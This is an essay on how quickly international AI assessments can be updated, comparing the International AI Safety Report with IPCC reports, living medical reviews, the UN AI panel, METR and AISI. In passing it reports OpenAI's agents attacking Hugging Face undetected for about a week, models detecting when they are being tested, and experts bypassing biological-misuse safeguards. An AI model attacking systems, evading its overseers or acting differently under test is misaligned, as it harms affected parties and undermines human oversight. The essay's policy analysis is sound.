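The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) announces its cut-off dates for literature in advance. The physical science volume of its Sixth Assessment Report could cite only papers that journals had accepted by 31 January 2021. It came out on 9 August, 190 days later and nearly eight years after the equivalent volume of the Fifth Assessment Report.

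Outside experts commented on two drafts of that volume, and governments joined them for the second. Together they submitted about 78,000 comments. Both rounds ended before the cut-off, so papers from the second half of 2020 could enter the chapters without another full round of expert review. The IPCC therefore gives its newest evidence the least scrutiny, even with its long timetable.

The authors then finished the chapters, and delegates from the member governments approved the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Authors attend these sessions to make sure the wording still matches the chapters. The 2021 session took only 12 of the 190 days, but governments can also cut content during approval. In 2014, they removed charts that grouped countries by income from the summary on cutting emissions. The benefit for the IPCC is that governments have accepted the final wording and can't easily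 disown it. The International AI Safety Report lacks that advantage because its Expert Advisory Panel only comments.

A long cycle costs the IPCC relatively little because its main numbers move slowly. The Sixth Assessment Report put warming at 1.09°C for 2011–2020, with a likely range of 0.95 to 1.20°C. The planet is warming by roughly 0.2°C per decade, so a production lag of 190 days makes the figure out of date by about

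0.2 × 190/3,650 ≈ 0.01°C.

Even an eight-year wait adds only about 0.16°C of warming, not much more than the margin of error in the original estimate. At METR's middle rate, the AI time horizon doubles every 131 days, so it grows 2.7-fold in 190 days.

The IPCC writes special reports on climate questions that can't wait for its next full assessment. Governments asked for one on 1.5°C of warming in December 2015, and the IPCC published it in October 2018, with a literature cut-off 146 days earlier. A special report covers a narrower subject but keeps the full review and line-by-line approval. The Key Updates also covered a narrower subject but used a shorter process, which helps explain the October update's estimated lag of 37 days.

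Climate researchers also update key numbers without redoing the full assessment. In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2022*, Forster and colleagues (2023) recalculated warming, emissions and other key measures with methods close to the IPCC's, and they planned to repeat this every year. Their paper went through a journal's peer review rather than government approval. It doesn't revise the IPCC's judgements, which is a sensible limit for a yearly update by a smaller group.

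### Living reviews in medicine

A systematic review in medicine gathers all the studies on a defined question, such as whether a drug reduces deaths, and assesses them together. *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) followed 100 of these reviews. It counted a review as needing an update if, for example, new trials changed whether a main result was statistically significant, changed the size of an effect by at least half, or revealed a serious harm. Half of the reviews needed an update within 5.5 years, and 23% within two years. The 7% that already needed one on the day they were published resemble the January 2025 edition, since o3 had surpassed some of the scores in that edition before it came out.

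In a living systematic review, reviewers address this delay by repeating their search on a fixed schedule, often monthly, and adding relevant studies as they appear. *Living Systematic Review* (Elliott et al., 2017) recommended this approach for questions that matter to a decision, where the existing evidence is uncertain and new research is likely to change the answer. Many questions about AI meet all three conditions.

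Cochrane, the best-known publisher of systematic reviews, doesn't require teams to republish a living review after every search. They can wait until new studies would change the conclusions, and in the meantime tell readers when they last searched and what they found. Each new version of a Cochrane review has its own identifier and a list of changes, and earlier versions remain available. A team can take a review out of living mode once the question is settled or new evidence has become unlikely.

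The World Health Organization (WHO) used a similar method for its living guideline on Covid-19 drugs. The first results of its large Solidarity trial appeared on 15 October 2020, and 36 days later WHO recommended against the antiviral remdesivir for hospital patients. In April 2022, after a newer trial, it recommended the drug for patients with milder illness at the highest risk of hospitalization. WHO could change this advice without rewriting its recommendations on other drugs, and doctors could see what had changed and when.

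Workload varied widely across the six pilot reviews that Millard and colleagues (2019) studied in *Feasibility and Acceptability of Living Systematic Reviews*. The teams screened between 3 and 300 references a month, and the work took them between five minutes and 32 hours. Participants wanted faster editing and publication, so frequent searching had not removed the delay at those stages.

A living review can also fall behind when its subject grows too quickly. The first version of the living review *Prediction Models for Diagnosis and Prognosis of Covid-19* (Wynants et al., 2020) came out two weeks after its last search. It covered 31 models for predicting who had the disease or would become seriously ill, found by screening 2,696 titles. The third update covered 232 models, found by screening 37,421 titles. It came out in early 2021, about seven months after the main search, which was a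 longer lag than that of either full edition of the International AI Safety Report.

Frequent updating also creates a statistical problem. If a treatment has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Testing again after each equal batch of data raises that chance to about 14% after five tests and 19% after ten. AI reports rarely pool studies this way, but someone who reacts to every surprising score will also react to more flukes.

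### The UN panel's first year

The UN General Assembly set the mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in its resolution of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The resolution provides for 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and produce one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel may add thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel reviews existing research and makes no policy recommendations, but only the panel is barred from covering military AI.

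The Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. They first met on 3 March and elected their two co-chairs, according to the United Nations' answers to common questions. Their preliminary report came out on 1 July, 139 days after the appointment and 120 days after the first meeting. The appointment had come 170 days after the resolution, so choosing the members took longer than writing the report.

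The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The members described their report as a baseline for wider consultation with outside experts, so much of the outside scrutiny was to come after publication. They reported broad consensus but did not expect each member to endorse every point. Some small errors suggest haste. For example, the governance chapter refers readers to the wrong section for the discussion of evaluation, and the list of 386 references includes the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report twice.

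The UN panel gives no cut-off date in its introduction, but promises the best evidence available "at the time of publication". The references include a news story from 1 June 2026, which would put the production lag at 30 days or less, but one late news story is weak evidence of when the members last searched for research. The panel also cites METR's time-horizon page as of 8 May.

One of the UN panel's figures changed even during this short lag. The panel reported that the best score on the mathematics test FrontierMath had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Its chart of the Epoch AI data behind this claim ends in the spring, so the 88% almost certainly predates Epoch AI's correction of the test in June.

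#### A brief prompted by an incident

The UN panel's first thematic brief was about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which was not among the possible subjects the panel had listed, such as child safety and the environment. The brief came out on 21 September 2026, 63 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and 26 days after METR published its investigation.

The UN panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that the UN Secretary-General then encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage further with it. The brief's counts of agents and messages match METR's. The panel could respond within weeks largely because investigators had already done the time-consuming work.

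The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), makes both careful and sweeping claims. It says the brief separates what happened from what might happen later, and does not predict a severe loss of control. It also says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a lot to conclude from one incident, even with the wider research the brief reviews. An outside reviewer might well have asked for milder wording.

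#### Overlap with the International AI Safety Report

Bengio leads both projects. Bernhard Schölkopf is a member of the UN panel and is listed as a senior adviser in the second Key Update. The UN also nominates a representative to the Expert Advisory Panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Both projects cover AI capabilities, cyberattacks, biological weapons and control over AI agents. The UN panel also covers subjects such as farming, education, children's rights and the many languages that AI handles badly.

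The UN panel cites the February 2026 edition as evidence for some of its statements, including that inference scaling is helping to drive progress. The edition's evidence was at least 213 days old when the panel repeated this claim in July. The claim may well still be right, but someone who looks only at the date on the cover will think the evidence is newer than it is.

The two projects also define loss of control differently. The February edition's definition requires that people have no clear path to regaining control. The UN panel's brief uses the term for any situation in which people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The attack on Hugging Face did not meet the February definition. Whether it met the newer one is less clear, because for about a week OpenAI did not know that it had a system to stop. An official who read both texts could easily think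 the evidence had changed when only the definition had.

According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting in New York in May 2027. If Bengio's International AI Safety Report team times its third full edition to the Geneva summit in June, governments will receive two long assessments from overlapping groups within a few weeks, after many months with neither. Publishing them about six months apart would give readers newer evidence on the shared subjects without any extra writing.

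### Publishing without multinational review

METR adds a model to its time-horizon page once it finishes measuring it, so readers don't have to wait for a new edition. It dates each addition and numbers the versions of its method, which helps an official who copied a figure before the March correction. METR can update the page quickly partly because it measures only one kind of ability, uses its own tests, and doesn't need some 30 nominees to comment on what the result means for jobs or biological weapons.

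The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) based the first edition of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, on two years of its own tests, so it could include results that no outside literature contained. In one comparison, AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to get around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. AISI depends on developers for access, and outsiders can't repeat many of its tests, so readers have to trust the institute more than they would a review of published papers. AISI revised its estimate of how fast cyber capabilities were growing before publishing a second edition.

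### Features that could transfer

| Publication | What sets the cut-off | Review before publication | Interval | What it gives up for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC assessment | Date announced in advance | Experts and governments; line-by-line approval of the summary | Several years | Very little |
| Living medical review | Date of the last search | Usually a journal's or publisher's | Searches often monthly; new versions as needed | Breadth |
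| UN panel's annual report | Not established; 1 June 2026 or later for the first | The panel itself | About a year | Wider consultation beforehand |
| UN panel's thematic brief | Not established | Not established; first brief issued unedited | As needed | Editing |
| METR's time-horizon page | Date of each measurement | METR | Continuous | Breadth |
| AISI's trends report | AISI's own tests | No multinational review | One edition in December 2025 | Results that outsiders can check |
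| Key Update | Not stated | Expert Advisory Panel and senior advisers | 41 days between the two | Breadth and a longer review |

The table can't show how much publishing more often would improve an assessment, because the publications also differ in subject, staff, funding and legal standing. METR and AISI produce evidence, while the others mostly summarise it. The UN panel had a shorter lag than the International AI Safety Report, but it also had a new mandate and a fixed meeting in Geneva to prepare for. Nobody has run the same assessment on two timetables and compared the results.

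Some habits look useful at almost any publication frequency, and stating a cut-off date for evidence is the easiest. Both full editions give one, but the Key Updates do not. Dating each important claim would be better still, because a report can combine a test from last month with a study from two years ago. It would also help other bodies, such as the UN panel, avoid passing on old evidence under a new date.

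Choosing an update trigger takes more thought. If Bengio's team had promised a correction whenever an independent measurement differed from a printed figure by at least a factor of two, the half-hour time horizon in the February 2026 edition would have needed one by 20 April at the latest, when the best figure was 1.5 hours. METR's result of 3 hours and 6 minutes would have required another on 8 May, 18 days later. With a factor of four, the team would have issued only one correction, in May. The higher threshold means less work and fewer reversals, but it would have left a figure that was too low by a factor of three in place for longer.

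Without the word "independent" in that rule, OpenAI's own score for o3 on FrontierMath would have triggered a correction in December 2024, and Epoch AI's much lower result for the released model would have triggered another in April 2025.

For claims without a number, the team could say in advance what would change its mind. For example, the edition stated that AI could not carry out cyberattacks on its own. The trigger for revisiting that statement might have been "a model completes a realistic attack in an independent test", and the team would at least have had to consider whether AISI's April results met it. A trigger would be harder to write for the balance between attackers and defenders, because there is no agreed way to measure that balance. Medical reviewers have an easier task, since their questions are narrower and the trials they review are more alike.

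Once a trigger is met, the team could change only the affected claim, date the change and keep the old wording available, as WHO did with remdesivir. A specialist and the Chair could probably check a new test score within days, but a changed judgement about biological weapons should still go to the Expert Advisory Panel. The team would also need to check the rest of the 155-page report for sentences that depend on the old claim, which gets harder with every correction.

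Cochrane's practice of telling readers about searches that change nothing would have been useful in 2026. No Key Update followed the February edition, and readers could not tell whether the team had looked at the new evidence and found the edition still good enough, or had not looked. A dated one-paragraph note would have let them know. It could also have listed important studies still to come, as Cochrane reviews do. The edition listed the trial of novices in biology this way, but a reader in October would not learn from the page that the results had arrived.

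## Who used the updates, and the arguments over a faster schedule

There is less public evidence of attention to the Key Updates than to the full editions. It shows that people noticed the updates, but not that anyone changed a decision because of them. People who study international AI assessments also disagree about whether faster publication would be the most useful improvement.

### Governments, parliaments and summits

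On 29 January 2025, the day the first full edition came out, the UK's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, sent a copy to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. In his covering letter, Kyle (2025) presented the report alongside the government's new plan to use AI for economic growth and better living standards. The committee published the letter a week later, according to UK Parliament's *Correspondence from Secretary of State* (2025).

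Brief web searches up to 7 October 2026 found no similar paper for either Key Update. This is weak evidence that none exists, since a fuller search of committee papers might find one. The letter is also weak evidence of use, because Kyle was forwarding a report that his own government had commissioned, and we can't tell from a letter on a committee's website whether any member opened the report.

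At the launch, the UK government predicted that the January 2025 edition would become "the global handbook on AI safety". But the communiqué of the Paris summit did not mention it, according to *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, a talk by Knott, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington. Knott thought this was perhaps unsurprising, because the writers had missed chances to give governments concrete advice, such as to fund enforcement agencies better. The report's rules forbid such advice, so his complaint is really about its mandate. If the communiqué left out a full edition timed for the summit, a short update released without a summit was even less likely to get official notice.

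The clearest official sign that anyone used a Key Update comes from Australia. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarised the October update on its website and added that it "points to the need for more work on governing the use of AI". Bengio's team recommended no policy, so the department drew that conclusion itself. The page lists three findings, on better capabilities, more autonomous systems and models that detect when they are being tested. It leaves out the stronger safeguards against biological misuse, which were arguably the most important news in the update.

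The department's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the publication date as 3 February 2025, a year too early. An official who sorted the department's pages by date would find the newest report dated earlier than both updates.

Bengio did not expect the full edition to have dramatic effects. He told Transformer in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview published on the day of the February launch, that he did not expect treaties to come out of the summit in India but hoped for informal coordination between countries. Such coordination rarely produces documents with references, so a report could influence it without being cited. The interview mentions the October update but not the November one.

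Scholarly citations would be a poor measure too. Both updates have titles that begin "International AI Safety Report 2025", so an incomplete citation of either can be mistaken for a citation of the January edition. The October update was the series' newest account of capabilities for only 111 days, and many academic papers take longer than that to write. From February 2026, researchers could cite the next full edition for most of the same findings. Bengio's team cited the October update as the first reference in the November one, but that doesn't show whether anyone else used it.

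### Late reports and old news

Some readers hear about a full edition long after it comes out. In September 2026, The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, presented the February findings as news from a release at Daystar University. The article has no date, but a search index has a copy from 17 September, 226 days after the edition was published. By then, the edition's newest evidence was 291 days old.

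Much of the article was still current, including its passages on deepfakes, watermarks and the difficulty of regulating under uncertainty. But it said that 700 million or more people used leading AI systems each week, while the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had reported in July that over a billion people used conversational AI weekly. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but the article would have given a Kenyan reader a fairly old picture of how widespread AI is. It also did not mention the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier, in July.

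A Key Update published in the summer might not have helped these readers, because somebody in Kenya would still have had to notice it and report on it. A visible evidence cut-off date would have been more useful, because a journalist who saw "evidence to November 2025" on the first page could at least have passed the date on.

Even prompt summaries can repeat old evidence. techUK, a British technology trade association, published *The release of the International AI Safety Report 2026* on the day the edition came out. It told members that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. The October Key Update had already reported that result, and o3 had been on sale for nearly ten months. techUK also described a leap to hands-on knowledge that used to take years in a laboratory. That interpretation was soon out of date, because fifteen days later the trial of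 novices in biology found no clear advantage for people who had AI.

Knott updated the January 2025 edition himself in a talk soon after the Paris summit, when the report had been out for only a few weeks. He added a "Stop press" about new studies suggesting that people were taking up AI faster than researchers had thought, and for more tasks. On energy use, he reminded his audience that the report predated DeepSeek. An expert can make such corrections while preparing a talk, but updates should be most helpful to readers such as busy officials, who often can't.

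### The authors' case for updates

In the Transformer article that accompanied the October update, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued that policymakers need timely evidence to make wise decisions. They added that people soon get used to new capabilities, which become "footnotes in product updates", and that this makes it difficult to judge how fast AI is improving.

The argument about memory is a good one. Two yearly reports show only one rate of change, so readers need at least a third measurement to tell whether progress is speeding up. An update between the two reports can supply it. Some of the changes in 2025 were also large. For example, the article reports that GPT-4.1 found seven confirmed, previously unknown software flaws, while GPT-5 found 22.

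Bengio, Clare and Prunkl said that the update kept the report's high standards, its expert input and the backing of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. "Backing" is a loose word for this, since Bengio stated in the update itself that the Expert Advisory Panel had "provided technical feedback only". The Panel does not approve the full editions either, so the team lost little formal approval by working faster. The faster schedule did leave less time for comments, and probably meant that fewer people commented.

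Another difficulty, according to a reader who commented under the article, is that businesses would need a long time to work out what existing models can do even if developers stopped improving them. By the time the average business had understood GPT-5, the reader wrote, GPT-7 would probably be out. If that is right, an official who deals with productivity or training loses little by reading last year's report. The argument is weaker for misuse, because a few skilled attackers who adopt a new model in its first week can do harm while the average business is still learning to use the old one.

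The three authors also acknowledged that AI's effects on society take time to appear, and that researchers then need time to collect and analyse the data. Their case is therefore much stronger for updates on AI's capabilities than for updates on its effects on jobs or public debate.

### The case for slow, broadly reviewed assessment

Proposals for a broadly accepted scientific body on AI are older than the International AI Safety Report. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), published a few months before the Bletchley summit, described a possible Commission on Frontier AI, modelled partly on the climate panel and on the scientists who assess damage to the ozone layer. Besides dangerous capabilities, the commission would have assessed the benefits of AI and the effects of regulation on innovation.

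*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for going slowly. It grew out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in July 2024. It argues that governments are more likely to act on findings they helped produce, and that officials who take part carry a shared understanding of the problem into other negotiations and domestic policy. Reaching agreement therefore has political value of its own, even if it delays the text. The drawbacks are that including more countries slows the work and that political interests may dilute the findings.

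Ireland's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel published a short dissent to the Interim Report, expressing concern that its general tone was "excessively negative" (Pouget and colleagues). The Chair's rules allowed the report to be published with the dissent attached. If governments had needed to agree on the wording, the writers would have had to settle the argument about tone before publication. Ireland might then have been more willing to rely on the report, but other readers would have had to wonder what the writers had softened to reach agreement.

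*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a position paper about a leading machine learning conference, also takes the climate panel as its model. It attributes the panel's legitimacy partly to a broad call for nominations, and notes that the panel has produced six assessment reports in 37 years, each closely tied to international climate policy.

None of these works argues against updates. Pouget and colleagues wanted two reports, one covering many subjects from a UN process lasting several years, and another on the risks of advanced AI, produced by independent scientists at least once a year. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, presented the same division as the start of a solution. The Key Updates fit easily with the more frequent of the two reports. Claire Dennis, one of the two lead authors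 on the Pouget paper, is listed among the secretariat staff for the October update.

However, the slower, government-approved assessment does not exist. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific process under the UN might gain neither technical depth on AI risks nor the legitimacy of involving governments. The UN set up a scientist-led panel anyway, so both main international assessments are now fast by the standards of climate science, and governments approve the text of neither, so evidence for the benefits of slow agreement still has to come from other fields.

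Even the UN's lighter arrangement took a long time to set up. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) traces it to an advisory body created in 2023. Governments adopted the idea in 2024, and Costa Rica and Spain then led negotiations over the terms, which the article calls "arduous". The panel published its first findings in July 2026, at least two and a half years after the advisory body began. Most of that time went into setup that would not be repeated, but requiring governments to approve each text as well would add months to every report.

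It is also uncertain whether acceptance requires broad participation. Pouget and colleagues themselves cite the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that the UK government commissioned on its own and published in 2006. The UN still drew on it because of its quality and relevance. This is only one example, but the International AI Safety Report, also commissioned by the UK, could gain influence in the same way.

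Participants in the expert workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) saw the appeal of a body like the climate panel, which compares independently developed models and communicates a central view. But AI companies have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems. The body would need protection from that pressure, without excluding so many members that it lost its legitimacy. The paper treats this as at least as much a political problem as a technical one, and doesn't resolve it.

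### Continuous tracking instead of reports

Participants in the same workshop wanted institutions to monitor AI over time, because assumptions about capabilities, use and threats go out of date. These institutions would collect incident reports and data on how customers use models, and use them to decide when to review a risk assessment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also supports an Information Sharing and Analysis Center for AI, a neutral body through which companies would quickly share what they know about threats. Banking and other industries already have such centres.

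Anthropic's disclosure at the end of July 2026 covered break-ins during tests going back to April. If the company knew about the earliest case at the time, a duty to report it promptly could have made it public about three months earlier. A more frequent Key Update could not have done that, because the news was not yet public.

But companies can only report incidents they have noticed, and OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The proposal also relies on industry to lead the rapid sharing, even though the workshop had just identified companies' incentives to understate risks. A centre that depended on voluntary reports would probably receive many reports about outside attackers and fewer about its members' own mistakes.

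In its July report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promised progressive updates throughout the year and wrote that any snapshot of the field "requires a commitment to revision". It still plans a yearly report, and the workshop did not propose abolishing reports either. A possible objection, which deserves an answer, is that live data should replace periodic assessment altogether, because officials should not have to wait for an edition when METR and others publish new measurements within weeks.

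A live page is better for an official who needs a single number, such as the current time horizon. It can't explain whether a longer time horizon makes a biological attack more likely, or how much weight to give a company's own test when an outside trial conflicts with it. Writers need time and critics to make those judgements well. Continuous tracking also favours whatever is easy to count. The October update's two paragraphs on AI companions, for instance, covered a risk that nobody had a good way to track continuously.

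### Missing evidence and private information

Another objection is that publication is the wrong thing to speed up, because the evidence policymakers most need either does not exist or belongs to companies. Pouget and colleagues described much of the best data on advanced AI as proprietary and closely guarded. They said companies could share data such as model evaluation results, deployment statistics and observed effects on users. The Interim Report had no mechanism for taking in such data.

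Two findings from 2026 give a rough idea of how far the objection holds. One is the length of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete, and the other is the help that models such as o3 gave to novices in a laboratory. By 7 October 2026, the International AI Safety Report and its updates had reported neither result. For someone who relied entirely on the series, the delay by then was eight months from the release of Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and almost 18 months from the release of o3 on 16 April 2025.

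| Finding | From release to public result | From public result to 7 October 2026 | Share of the delay that instant publication would have removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 days | 229 days | 94% |
| Help for novices from o3 and similar models | 308 days | 231 days | 43% |

Nearly all of the delay for the time horizon came from waiting for a new report, while more than half of the delay for the biology trial came from running the experiment and writing it up. Instant publication would have made no difference on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, because nobody has settled that question.

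The objection is therefore right about some of the most serious risks but mostly wrong about capabilities. Secrecy is also only part of the problem. The biology trial took a long time because laboratory work is slow, not because a company was hiding the results. Money and planning could shorten such studies somewhat. Access to company data would help more with questions about use, such as how often people ask a model for help with attacks and how often it refuses.

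Pouget and colleagues proposed getting that data through trusted intermediaries, which would receive confidential information from companies, then filter, combine and anonymise it before publication. Governments could encourage accurate reporting through legal requirements or safe harbour rules that protect companies from some penalties when they disclose a problem. One participant in the 2024 workshop reported real interest from industry. However, outside researchers could not check the original data, so they would have to trust both the company that supplied it and the intermediary that decided what to leave out.

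Knott put more weight on legally requiring companies to disclose information. The January 2025 edition had described an information gap between AI companies and everyone else, which he found most noticeable before a product's release. He pointed to the EU's AI Act, which imposes many duties before release, but added that some risks become apparent only afterwards. A single disclosure at launch would miss those risks, so any such law would need to require reporting for as long as a model is in use.

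Even if companies disclosed more data, many governments would still depend on others to interpret it. According to the UN panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and the institutions that could do so independently are "embryonic". A finance ministry in a small country can do very little with a spreadsheet of refusal rates; it needs a short, reviewed explanation of what they mean. If companies began releasing such data every few months, a yearly report would be the main source of delay on far more subjects than it is now.
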